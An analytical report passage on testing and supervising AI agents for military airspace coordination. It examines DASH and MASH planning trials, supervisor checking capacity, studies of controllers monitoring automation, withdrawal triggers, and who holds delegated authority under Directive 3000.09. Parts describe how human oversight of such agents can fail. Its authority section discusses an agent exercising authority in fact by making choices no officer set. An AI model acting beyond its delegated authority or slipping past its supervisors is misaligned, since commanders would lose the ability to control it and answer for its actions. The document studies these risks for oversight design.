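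In the first sprint, in mid-2025, battle managers worked through a scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them, according to ExecutiveGov. Practice alone could have made the second attempt faster, a weakness that could also affect later sprints. Testers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools by having half the teams start with the tools.

The task in DASH-2, held in July 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for a given target, so it did not directly test airspace coordination. Major General Robert Claude told journalists that human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action (worked-out options for solving a tactical problem), while the software produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The software was therefore about 400 times faster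 per option.

Other officials gave different figures. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds would be 120 times faster, so Ohlund and Claude were probably timing different things. An airman who took part said the task took about 10 minutes without the machines.

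These speeds also leave out the time a person needs to check the results. In the 1992 civil simulation by Cardosi and colleagues, controllers took 17.7 seconds on average to respond to one suggested manoeuvre. At that rate, checking ten options would take about three minutes, and the whole process would be about five times faster than the human staff. A strike plan is more complicated than a turn, so the real advantage may be smaller. Two of the companies produced more than 6,000 solutions each for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. An operator could not read them all and would in practice depend on the software's ranking.

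The officials also differed on the quality of the software's output. Claude said its options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and described the errors as subtle, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather. Ohlund said the software's error rate was similar to that of humans, and the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) called its accuracy "on par with human performance".

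Both accounts can be true, because people under pressure make unworkable plans too. But at the same error rate, a program that proposes more options will produce more bad ones. If 30 percent of options are unusable, a person who proposes three will produce about one bad option, while a program that proposes 300 will produce 90. A hurried supervisor is also most likely to miss subtle errors.

About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised this to more than 90 percent. The published accounts do not describe a second run with the correction in place to test this projection, and a fix for one set of problems may cause errors in another.

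### DASH-3 and the 97 percent figure

The third sprint, in September 2025, required broader plans. The problems included an airstrike, aircraft whose home base was damaged, and a disabled Navy vessel that needed protection. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on them, as did tools from six companies and a team from the host squadron.

Henley reports the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid" 97 percent of the time, and the software could produce an option in under a minute. The human operators took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were valid. Henley works in public affairs for the wing that includes the host squadron, and the figures come from Ohlund's own programme.

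Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution in an interview for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems involving land, sea, space and cyber forces, although most of the operators had trained for air operations. One operator had only two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. To create time pressure, the organisers gave them an hour for the problems. The operators also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

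Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material beforehand, which the operators tended to forget or misremember. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use, so its score reflects human preparation as well as software. In the valley, nobody would have time to prepare the data this way after the first radio call, before the shelling began.

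The 48 percent figure shows that people can do badly when they have to absorb a lot of new information quickly, and software that retains all of it could help them. The figure is a poor estimate of how well experienced controllers do their normal job, because aircraft would collide every day if civil controllers got half their decisions wrong.

The comparison is also between the best tool and human operators in general. Choosing a winner after the event inflates its score, since some of its success is likely to be luck. If six equally good tools were each right 80 percent of the time and each produced 20 options, there would be a 75 percent chance that at least one would score 90 percent or more. A fair test would give the winner a new set of problems. The Air Force does not appear to have published such a retest, the other tools' scores, or the number of options behind the 97 percent.

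The published accounts also leave out who judged the plans and whether the judges knew which ones came from software. The Bluebird researchers, by contrast, published how well their examiners agreed.

The organisers also handled weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully represent it. They told operators when an airfield had closed or a flight would be late. The experiment therefore can't show whether the tools had overcome the kind of error that Claude described after DASH-2.

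Ohlund said his team observed no "hallucinations", meaning false or irrelevant output from the software. This proves little without a count of the options checked. By the rule of three, if the team checked 100 options and found no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the results as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

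An adviser can be useful if 97 percent of its plans are valid, but an agent that acts alone would need to do much better. If it settled six conflicts an hour and 3 percent of its plans were invalid, it would issue an invalid plan every five or six hours. Most invalid plans would not endanger anyone. But even if only one in 1,000 did, the agent would issue a dangerous plan about every 5,600 hours, roughly 18 times as often as the limit of one per 100,000 hours allows.

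According to Ohlund, none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for developing a plan that units can carry out.

### Joining the tools together in 2026

The next experiment, MASH (the "multi" version of DASH), joined several steps over two weeks in May 2026. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes its three functions. One program recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the capabilities that could do it, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other help the choice required. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the programs so that tools from different companies could work in sequence.

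The main published result is an estimate by Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager. He said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tools it completed five or six in the same time. The team had a week of practice in between, and the developers were improving the tools throughout. An official from the laboratory reported that the number and quality of the plans rose in the second week, as one would expect from practice, better tools or both.

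Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that the analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. He didn't say how many plans were valid. That figure matters more when tools work in sequence, because errors accumulate. If each of three programs is right 97 percent of the time, all three are right 91 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, this falls to 73 percent, and at 70 percent each, to 34 percent. If software performed all 13 planning steps at 97 percent, about a third of the plans would contain an error. This assumes that errors are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier one. Having a person check the result after each step could greatly reduce errors, but would reduce the time saved.

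Another sprint followed in July 2026. A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* says teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected data on the operators' workload. An official concluded that well-designed tools can free an operator's attention, but the report contains no workload scores or error rates.

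In all these experiments, the software only advised. Ohlund compared it to a staff officer who prepares options for a general. Success in that role shows that people can use the software's suggestions, but if it had been acting alone, every bad suggestion that a person rejected would have become an instruction.

### Software that talks to pilots

Starsage, Raft's software for directing fighter pilots, performs a task closer to the coordinator's because it communicates with aircrews. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025), which relies on a report by Fox, describes an August 2025 test by the U.S. Air Force and Navy. Fighter pilots consulted Starsage to confirm that they were on the right flight path and to get faster reports of nearby enemy aircraft. Mishra, Raft's chief executive, said decisions that had taken minutes now took seconds.

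Confirming a flight path is a more modest task than choosing one, although the headline says that the pilots took directions. Semafor does not report how often Starsage was right, how many pilots took part, what happened when a pilot disagreed, or any comparison with a human battle manager on the same flights.

Raft has published more detail about another exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 5. The company says Starsage connected to Air Force control units in Guam and Nevada, spoke over live radios and answered a crew member's request for information. It also provided tactical control for live pilots, although they were connected through a simulation network. Raft reports that human operators found the software's speech almost flawless despite poor audio, and that it tracked live aircraft with "near-perfect accuracy".

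Some of these claims are easy to accept. Connecting new software to old radios is difficult, and Raft says its engineers found and fixed a previously unknown filter fault in the communications system. But "near-perfect" is vague. In Cardosi's 1993 study, civil pilots read back fewer than 1 percent of clearances incorrectly. A program that misheard 1 percent of messages could therefore sound impressive in a demonstration and still be less reliable than those pilots.

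This is one of the few trials to include degraded communications, because the audio was poor. Understanding poor audio is useful, but it does not show what Starsage would do if the radio went silent while two aircraft were converging. Raft sells the product, and without figures from the Air Force or the Navy, its account shows little more than that the system worked on the occasions Raft chose to describe.

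### A tool in wartime use

The U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command has successfully used AI tools in a real war to send threat intelligence to cockpits within seconds. According to Military Times, a team of nine used software "bots" to convert Top Secret intelligence to the lower Secret level so that it could appear in cockpits and in the ground stations that control large drones. People supervised the process but no longer handled every step.

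Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the command, told senators that data from the previous 60 days supported his claim about the aircraft saved, but he did not present the data at the hearing. To judge the claim, an analyst would need to know how many crews received a warning, how many changed course because of it, and how many of those the enemy would otherwise have hit, which can only be estimated. Iran had reportedly destroyed about 24 Reaper drones by then. Those losses show that the tool did not remove the danger, but they are consistent with Conley's claim because they might have been higher without it.

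The tool delivers information and does not decide who may use which airspace, but it is relevant because a coordinator depends on the same kind of delivery and because the tool ran for weeks in a real war. If it had run continuously for all 60 days (1,440 hours) without a serious error, the rule of three would still only give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 480 hours. Conley did not claim that the tool had made no errors.

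### What the trials left unmeasured

Most of these trials measured the software's speed or the quality of its plans, and nearly all the results come from people responsible for the programme or product.

| Trial | What the published results cover | Compared with | Who reports the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTARTE, 2022 | Delivery of tracks, and time to produce routes in simulation | No stated comparison | DARPA and the Air Force |
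| ASTARTE at Nellis, 2023 | Reliance on older systems, and users' understanding | Earlier ASTARTE tests | The Air Force, quoting DARPA's programme manager |
| DASH-2, 2025 | Speed, number and validity of options | Battle managers without the tools | Air Force officials |
| DASH-3, 2025 | Speed and validity of options | American, Canadian and British operators | The official who ran the experiment |
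| MASH, 2026 | Taskings completed in an hour | One team's own pace a week earlier | A participant and Air Force officials |
| Starsage, 2025 | Clarity of speech and accuracy of tracking, without figures | No stated comparison | Raft |
| Special operations tool, 2026 | Time to deliver intelligence | The earlier manual process | The commander whose unit used it |

None of the published accounts includes measured distances between aircraft under the software's direction. DARPA came closest when it reported that ASTARTE had kept everyone separated in its simulated battle. In civil research, the Bluebird examination did check for losses of separation.

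Evidence on lost links is missing too, apart from Raft's remarks about poor audio. A civil agent such as Mallard already simulates radio failures when it plans, so military testers could reasonably ask the same of a coordinator. They would need to cut the link at an awkward moment, such as when the helicopter is on the ground and its lease is about to expire, and record how long it takes until every user is in an approved state.

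No published account describes an attempt to deceive the software, such as feeding it false tracks or forged messages. DASH-3 included problems about jamming and electronic signals, but these were situations for the tools to plan around, not interference with the data they received. Conley's tool operated against a real enemy, and it is not public whether that enemy tried to mislead it.

Testing has hardly covered *long operation*. The simulations in DASH-2 lasted 45 minutes, and the operators in DASH-3 had an hour. Some faults take longer than that to appear. Clock drift, for example, may take about seven hours to exceed the one-second allowance in the proof about leases. An agent might also slow down as its list of old tracks grows, or carry a mistake from one shift into the next.

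The military may have classified results that fill some of these gaps. A commander with access should ask for the number of runs and failures as well as the conclusions. The 2025 tools were built in two-week sprints, and current ones would probably score higher. But planning scores don't measure how well a tool keeps aircraft separated, handles lost links and deception, or performs over long periods.

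Testing for these would be practical. Suppose testers simulate the ten minutes in the valley 300 times each with an unannounced drone, a false track, a broken link and a delayed casualty. If the agent handles all 300 runs of each kind without a failure, its failure rate in each situation is below about 1 percent. The 1,200 runs would take 200 hours, which four simulators could complete in just over six eight-hour days. The runs must differ in timings, positions and weather, because 300 copies of one run would show little more than a single run.

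A failure rate of 1 percent per broken link would not meet the limit of 1 in 100,000 hours, because if a link broke every 100 hours, the agent could fail once in 10,000 hours. But a test that established this rate would measure how the agent handles a broken link, which is what matters, and a badly designed agent would probably fail within the first few hours.

After that, the agent could run for several days without a restart, receiving live tracks but sending no instructions. This would test its predictions against real aircraft without putting them at risk, though it could not show how crews would respond to its instructions. A commander could then let it direct a few drones in reserved airspace, where a failure might destroy a drone but would be unlikely to kill anyone.

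## What a human supervisor can notice and correct

A commander who delegates airspace coordination to an agent will usually assign a person to watch it and step in when it makes a mistake. That person can catch mistakes only in what they have time to check. Experiments also suggest that people may respond more slowly to a program's mistakes when the program does more of the work.

### How many instructions one person can check

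Suppose an agent produces six instructions a minute and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to check each one, slightly more than the 17.7 seconds that controllers averaged in the 1992 simulation by Cardosi and colleagues. Checking all six would take 120 seconds, so a supervisor who does nothing else can check at most three of them each minute.

When the agent produces six instructions a minute and the supervisor can check only three, the degree of delegation determines what happens to the other three. If the agent only advises, they join a queue. After ten minutes the queue holds thirty instructions, and a new one waits ten minutes to be checked. If the agent acts unless vetoed, the three unchecked instructions go out anyway. If the agent acts alone, all six go out, and the supervisor has to spot a bad one from the way the aircraft move.

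Lighter traffic helps less than the averages suggest, because instructions tend to arrive in bunches. If they arrive at random and each check takes s seconds, the average wait before a check begins is

ρs / 2(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that checking takes up. At two instructions a minute, ρ is two-thirds and the average wait is 20 seconds. With the check itself, the supervisor reaches a decision after 40 seconds, which is too late for a 30-second veto. At one instruction a minute, the decision takes 25 seconds on average, so most vetoes would arrive in time. A single supervisor can therefore make a veto work at about one instruction a minute, a sixth of what this agent produces.

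### Setting limits and reviewing exceptions

The supervisor can save time by deciding beforehand what the agent may do without asking. In the valley, the agent might be free to move either drone by up to 500 metres within reserved airspace, while any delay to the helicopter would need approval. Suppose nine in ten instructions fall within such limits, so that the supervisor receives 0.6 exceptions a minute. Even if each takes 40 seconds, because the supervisor first has to work out what is going on, they take only 24 seconds a minute.

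By the same formula, an exception still takes 53 seconds on average from referral to decision. Exceptions should therefore wait for approval rather than go ahead after 30 seconds without a reply, and every affected user needs somewhere safe to wait.

At six instructions a minute, an agent that is wrong 1 percent of the time issues 3.6 bad instructions an hour. A supervisor who checks a random half of all instructions, and never misjudges one, misses an average of 1.8 bad ones an hour. Reviewing just the exceptions catches more mistakes only if more than half of the bad instructions are exceptions. This is likely when an agent oversteps its authority, since an attempt to stop the guns firing breaks an obvious limit, but unlikely when its air picture is wrong, because a drone's 200-metre move towards an undetected helicopter looks routine.

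The supervisor should use some of the time saved to check a random sample of routine instructions. Checking one a minute would bring the supervisor's total work to 44 seconds a minute and cover 60 of the 324 routine instructions in an hour. Most bad instructions would still go unchecked, but after five hours without finding a bad instruction, the supervisor would know that the error rate for routine instructions was probably below 1 percent.

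Some in the defence industry expect people to withdraw further from supervision. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, envisages humans starting "in the loop" and ending up outside it. Hiatt was discussing defence against drones that leave only seconds to respond. An agent that coordinates friendly aircraft often has more time, so his argument applies only to its most urgent decisions.

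### Experiments on monitoring conflict detection

The arithmetic depends on a supervisor recognising a bad instruction when checking it. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested this with experienced, fully qualified controllers and a program that warned of conflicts. They simulated a scheme called Free Flight, in which pilots had most of the responsibility for choosing their routes and staying apart, and controllers mainly monitored.

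In the first experiment, the program was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, it made mistakes, and the controllers were worse at detecting one conflict with its help than without it. This result matters because the controllers were professionals doing a familiar kind of task. But it concerns only one conflict, so we can infer little from it about how often the same thing would happen over a working shift.

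One explanation, suggested by research summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), is that people pay less attention to information that a program already monitors for them. This can be a sensible way to divide limited attention, as long as the program works.

General Aviation News (2009) described an experiment in which Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with one of four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had relied on more automation were less able to detect collisions.

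Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured how long people take to take over from automation. In the study, 204 undergraduates each managed simulated air traffic for 90 minutes, with about eight aircraft on the screen at once. For half the participants, the program highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the participant decided which pairs were in conflict. For the other half, the program resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both programs missed the same six of the 30 conflicts.

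The two groups caught similar proportions of the missed conflicts, but participants whose program normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer. The helicopter and the drone in the valley would get 1.1 kilometres closer to each other in that time. Participants who had only highlighting did raise more false alarms.

Participants also rated their workload, tiredness and trust every three minutes on a ten-point scale. They were 1.75 times less likely to catch a conflict the program had missed for each point their workload rose above their own average, and 1.4 times less likely for each point their tiredness did. Higher trust than usual went with better detection, perhaps because participants who had learned when the program could fail felt more confident about it. In an earlier experiment by the same team, higher trust had gone with slower responses. Several other findings also failed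 to repeat, so a force should not yet build a system that changes how much it delegates according to how operators say they feel.

Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* that a program that only highlights conflicts is not always safer. They gave 192 participants highlighting, automatic resolution or both, and made the automation fail once.

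| What participants had | What failed | Missed failures, compared with automatic resolution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Resolution only | 8 percentage points fewer, and detection 23.6 seconds faster |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points more |

Participants apparently used the highlighting to decide where to look, so they missed a conflict that it did not mark. The six failures in the study by Griffiths and colleagues may have led participants to search for themselves, while a single failure did not. A good agent will rarely fail, so its supervisor will be more like the participants who saw one failure.

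For the valley, this suggests giving the supervisor a conflict display that runs separately from the agent and, where possible, gets its position data from a different source. A display that shares the agent's air picture could fail at the same moment as the agent and leave the supervisor worse off than with no display.

Students may do worse than trained controllers, or they may be less set in their habits. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, studied 20 professional controllers and had usable data from 17. Each worked for eight minutes with advanced automation, eight with ordinary tools and eight with automation that malfunctioned. The sector held more than 15 aircraft on average. In the malfunction phase, the automation sometimes marked a conflict as being managed when it had done nothing about it.

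That failure is worth testing because a supervisor has little reason to look again at a conflict that appears solved. An agent's display should therefore mark a conflict as solved only when the aircraft's tracks have started to diverge. The study is weaker evidence of how well the controllers coped. Its main purpose was to relate brain activity to performance, and its performance score divided an expert's rating by the controller's own rating, so if the expert rated two controllers equally, the one who rated himself lower scored higher.

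### How accurate an agent must be to help

An imperfect program can still be better than none. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined 34 comparisons from 12 experiments and estimated that a program starts to help people when it is right about 65 percent of the time. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 72 percent, and both studies in which automation did harm came from the same research group.

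Only one of the 12 studies used certified controllers. They got almost no benefit from a program that missed a third of conflicts but raised no false alarms, and a moderate benefit from one that caught every conflict but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts. The programs also differed in overall accuracy, so this is weak evidence that misses do more harm than false alarms.

A commander should also ask how a supplier calculated its accuracy. Suppose 40 users make 780 pairs, ten of which are in conflict. An agent that finds five of those conflicts and raises five false alarms is right about 770 pairs, or 98.7 percent. If the count leaves out the 765 pairs it correctly ignored, it is right in only five of 15 cases. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's conflict-prediction software, which passed the 65 percent mark only when they counted the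 pairs it had correctly ignored.

Even a well-calculated average is a poor measure of a rare failure. In Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment, the harm appeared in the one conflict where the controllers needed to notice something themselves.

### Major Search's wrong turn

Civil air traffic control offers little experience of supervising such agents. According to Carvell and colleagues, no system in operation automates controllers' decisions. The most relevant first-hand account is from Major Greg Search, a test pilot who was the first in the U.S. Air Force to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside fighters. In autumn 2025, he was responsible for taking over from the software agent that flew the jet.

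In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) describes the software's first live flight on one of these aircraft. The agent had the simple task of holding a height and a speed inside a defined area and working out which way to turn to stay there. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, so he ordered the aircraft onto a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn that might have caused a collision. He does not explain why the agent turned the wrong way.

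Search's instinct as a test pilot is to stop when a machine surprises him, but he argues that operators of these agents need a different habit, because an agent's behaviour can be both unexpected and correct. Conventional software should do only what its programmers specified, so a surprise usually means a fault. He thinks the reason to buy an agent is that it can find solutions its operator did not think of. An operator who rejects everything unfamiliar loses that advantage over a remotely piloted drone.

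Search reviewed three draft volumes of operating manuals for these aircraft. He says no existing guidance teaches an operator to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". He proposes an "agent manual" on supervising agents, whichever aircraft they fly. The Air Force already has manuals for jobs that span many aircraft, such as flight testing and medical evacuation. He rejects three alternatives: orders from senior leaders, because operators should decide what is useful in combat; an instruction to "expect the unexpected", because it is too vague; and an amendment to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, because such detail doesn't belong there.

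His manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent, which may differ from how hard it is for a person. For an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area, a strike mission may be easier than the same support mission in an area of another shape. If one corner of a patrol area closes, a person adjusts the route, but an agent may start cutting across the area in a way nobody foresaw. The useful categories are therefore tasks such as staying inside a boundary. Operators should also compare each day's conditions with those the agent trained on.

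The manual would also replace intuition with probabilities. Simulators could estimate how reliably the agent performs each task. However, Search warns that live sensor data may be worse than training data, and that a faulty update can undo any amount of training.

The manual would also give a task a higher difficulty rating if it needs more commands than the operator has the attention to supply. Search says that an operator could land one drone with a joystick but might manage hundreds on fixed patrols. A fighter pilot racing to an interception might be able to send an agent one command every five minutes. If the task needs one every minute, the agent will have to do without four of every five commands.

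That last idea would transfer well to airspace coordination. A supervisor with 36 spare seconds a minute will have fewer once a radio fails and three crews start calling, so a delegation that was reasonable at noon may be too broad five minutes later. The limits should tighten automatically as the queue of exceptions grows, for example by admitting no new users.

### When a surprise should count as a fault

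*Search* describes an agent that flies one aircraft, whereas a coordinating agent tells everyone else where that aircraft will be. The helicopter crew can fly up the valley safely because the drones are where the plan puts them. If a drone makes an unannounced turn, however clever, the helicopter's clearance is based on an outdated plan.

The costs are also unequal. Suppose that stopping a good manoeuvre costs D, letting a dangerous one continue costs H, and p is the probability that a surprise is dangerous. Stopping the agent is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)D, which means

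p > D / (D + H)

If a collision is 1,000 times worse than losing a good manoeuvre, the supervisor should stop the agent whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.1 percent. No one can judge a surprising turn that precisely in a few seconds. Over an empty range, where the harm is only ten times the benefit, the threshold is about 9 percent, so waiting to see what the agent is doing is more reasonable.

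Search's own flight supports the cautious view. Faced with a possible collision, he made the aircraft predictable without waiting to find out whether the turn had merit. He does not report in his essay how many surprises turned out to be right, so the benefit he describes is still a hope based on early flights.

The two positions are compatible if the rule depends on who else is affected. An agent could fly freely inside airspace reserved for its aircraft, where a surprise endangers nobody else. If it leaves that airspace or misses an agreed time, the supervisor should treat this as a fault, even if the reason later proves to be good. In Search's patrol example, the agent could cut across the open part of the area but not the closed corner.

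While it is still planning, a coordinating agent can also safely surprise its supervisor, for example by proposing to send a helicopter up a valley before the guns fire when everyone had assumed it would go afterwards. The flying is still predictable if the supervisor has time to check the idea and every airspace user hears about it before anyone moves.

### Withdrawing control from the agent

According to the National Academies, some system failure is inevitable in air traffic control, however well engineers design and test the equipment. A force therefore has to plan how to take control away from an agent, and it should make that plan before the agent handles its first aircraft.

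The plan needs triggers that a person or a simple program can measure. With a trigger like "the agent seems unreliable", people would argue about whether it had been met when they most needed to act. The thresholds below are examples that a force would adjust after testing.

| Trigger | What stops at once | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor orders withdrawal | All new instructions from the agent | The supervisor |
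| Radar or an observer contradicts the agent's picture | Clearances in the affected volume | The supervisor, using the other source |
| The run-time monitor blocks three instructions in ten minutes | The planner's instructions, though the monitor keeps working | The supervisor |
| The agent loses contact with the supervisor for 30 seconds | New and renewed leases | Each user, by following its lost-link routine or the published procedures |
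| There are more users than the supervisor could handle by voice | Admission of new users | Nobody yet, because the agent keeps serving existing users until enough have left |

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites research in which automation seemed better suited to handling failures in time-critical situations, while people should take over in most others. The last few seconds before a collision are time-critical, so collision-avoidance equipment on the aircraft should stay on after the agent is off. The supervisor should know what that equipment will tell the crews to do, to avoid contradicting it as the controller did at Überlingen.

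The traffic must go to a named person who is already on duty, has a working radio and is not dealing with another emergency. That person also needs a list of users, heights, volumes and lease times that remains available when the agent fails. Carvell and colleagues note that British trainees still keep paper strips recording each aircraft's instructions. Printing the list every half minute would serve the same purpose in the valley.

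The transfer takes time. Suppose the supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice the failure and 60 to understand the situation, then 12 seconds for each user, half for the instruction and half for the readback. With n users, the agent's last instructions must keep everyone apart for at least

30 + 60 + 12n seconds

Five users need two and a half minutes and ten need three and a half. If the agent's clearances stay safe for only three minutes without further instructions, it should never have more than seven users. The times for five and ten users are guesses, and a force should replace them with times from drills.

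The supervisor has time to notice and correct a mistake only if the agent *ensures* separation, as the British examiners required of Hawk and Falcon. Mallard's 15-minute allowance for a radio failure may not be possible in the valley, because the guns have to fire sooner. The agent would therefore have to show how long each plan stays safe.

One broadcast can replace most of the separate instructions. The airspace control order could define a codeword, and every user who hears it would follow a published procedure: the drones fly to separate reserved volumes, the jet stays above 6,800 feet, and the helicopter leaves by the valley-floor route or stays on the ground. The battery holds its fire until a person clears the airspace, though shells already in flight need up to 40 seconds to land. The battery's commander must agree to this pause beforehand, since it could harm the patrol. Crews also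 need a way to authenticate the codeword, because an enemy could otherwise transmit it to stop the guns.

After the trigger clears, the supervisor should compare the agent's list of airspace users with the paper list, then return the agent's functions one at a time, starting with those that are only advisory. If the agent resumed control immediately, control could pass back and forth several times a minute, and crews would not know whose instructions to follow.

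### Keeping the skill to take over

A supervisor who rarely controls traffic will gradually get worse at it. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes the best-known example from aviation, the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The automatic flight system handed control to the crew after faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. Investigators listed lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes. Airline industry guidance now recommends that pilots practise manual flying regularly.

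Coordinators need the same practice, but first they need to learn the job by hand. British trainees work through about 30 simulator exercises in their first five months, long before they qualify. A force that trained its coordinators only to watch an agent would have nobody who could carry out the withdrawal plan.

Supervisors could run real traffic without the agent for part of each week, when the airspace is quiet, and practise heavier traffic in a simulator. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall considers simulations and exercises the key to operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft. Exercises in which the agent always works would build trust whether or not the agent deserved it, so some should include an unannounced failure, such as an unresolved conflict that the display marks as solved.

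Each drill should record how long the supervisor took to notice the failure, understand the situation and reach every user. If noticing and understanding take 120 seconds instead of the assumed 90, and clearances stay safe for three minutes, the supervisor has time to reach only five users. The commander should then lower the limit from seven to five until the supervisors get faster.

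## Who may delegate the authority and who answers for the result

A limit on an agent, such as a maximum of seven users, makes sense only if the commander had the right to give it the work. That right is clear if the agent only calculates, but less so if it decides who may enter the valley, because American doctrine defines airspace control as the exercise of delegated authority, and officers normally delegate authority to other officers.

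### A tool or a holder of authority

Under NATO doctrine, the airspace control authority delegates "tactical control", the local direction of movements needed for a task, to airspace control elements. The listed elements are all staffed organisations, whose personnel are expected to train continuously. The wider airspace control system consists of organisations, personnel, policies, procedures and facilities. Software fits most naturally among the facilities, along with radar.

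On this reading, the agent is only the element's tool, and each clearance it sends is its officer's clearance. Recent American policy supports this reading. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". A program is not an individual, so it can't be part of that chain. Forces already use similar tools. A published corridor keeps aircraft apart all day without anyone considering each flight, and the officer who published it answers for it.

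The other reading depends on who makes the choice. A corridor applies the same rule to everyone, but an agent may weigh the needs of one helicopter against those of one artillery battery, and the officer may never learn about it. If the agent sends six instructions a minute and its supervisor can check only three, no person has reviewed the other three. The agent is then exercising the authority in fact, regardless of how its role is formally described.

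Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a similar problem with weapons. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but in practice an operator makes the final decision. Whether such a weapon is autonomous depends on what its users let it do as well as on what it can do. An airspace agent could likewise start as a tool that only advises and begin to exercise authority when a commander lets it act alone, without any change to its code.

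The two readings are compatible because one concerns who is answerable and the other concerns who chose. An officer can hold the authority while the agent makes choices within it, but those choices should follow priorities the officer set beforehand. An officer who orders that urgent casualties go before resupply drones has settled any conflict between the two. If two urgent casualties need the same airspace and the agent picks the one whose helicopter will occupy it for less time, it is applying a priority that no officer chose, and it should have referred the case to a person.

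An agent also cannot pass on authority it does not hold. If the battalion's agent fails and the special operations team's agent takes over the east slope, control moves from one command to another with no person involved. Both commanders would have to agree to this transfer in advance and name the officer who becomes responsible when it happens. The airspace control order should tell crews that an instruction from the agent counts as the officer's instruction, because otherwise crews could reasonably treat it as advice.

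### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023.

The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

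The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires all the weapons it covers to let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive also requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

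CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that the earlier version of the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", though people often assume that it does. An organisation that wanted to develop an autonomous weapon had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. The 2023 revision made that process clearer without adding major limits. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, with ethical principles, a flowchart for the review and a working group to oversee it. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive still did not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and called for limits on waivers.

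The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December, so a commander should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 one.

### Whether the directive covers an agent that fires nothing

An agent that only assigns airspace falls outside the directive's definitions, because it neither selects nor attacks a target. It could come within them if the force connected it so that the battery's computer fired as soon as it received the agent's "clear" message, with no soldier in between. The agent's decision would then be a function of a weapon system, and the directive covers functions as well as complete weapons. The same could happen if the agent's data show that a loitering munition will attack whatever it finds in a new volume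 of air, and the agent sends it there.

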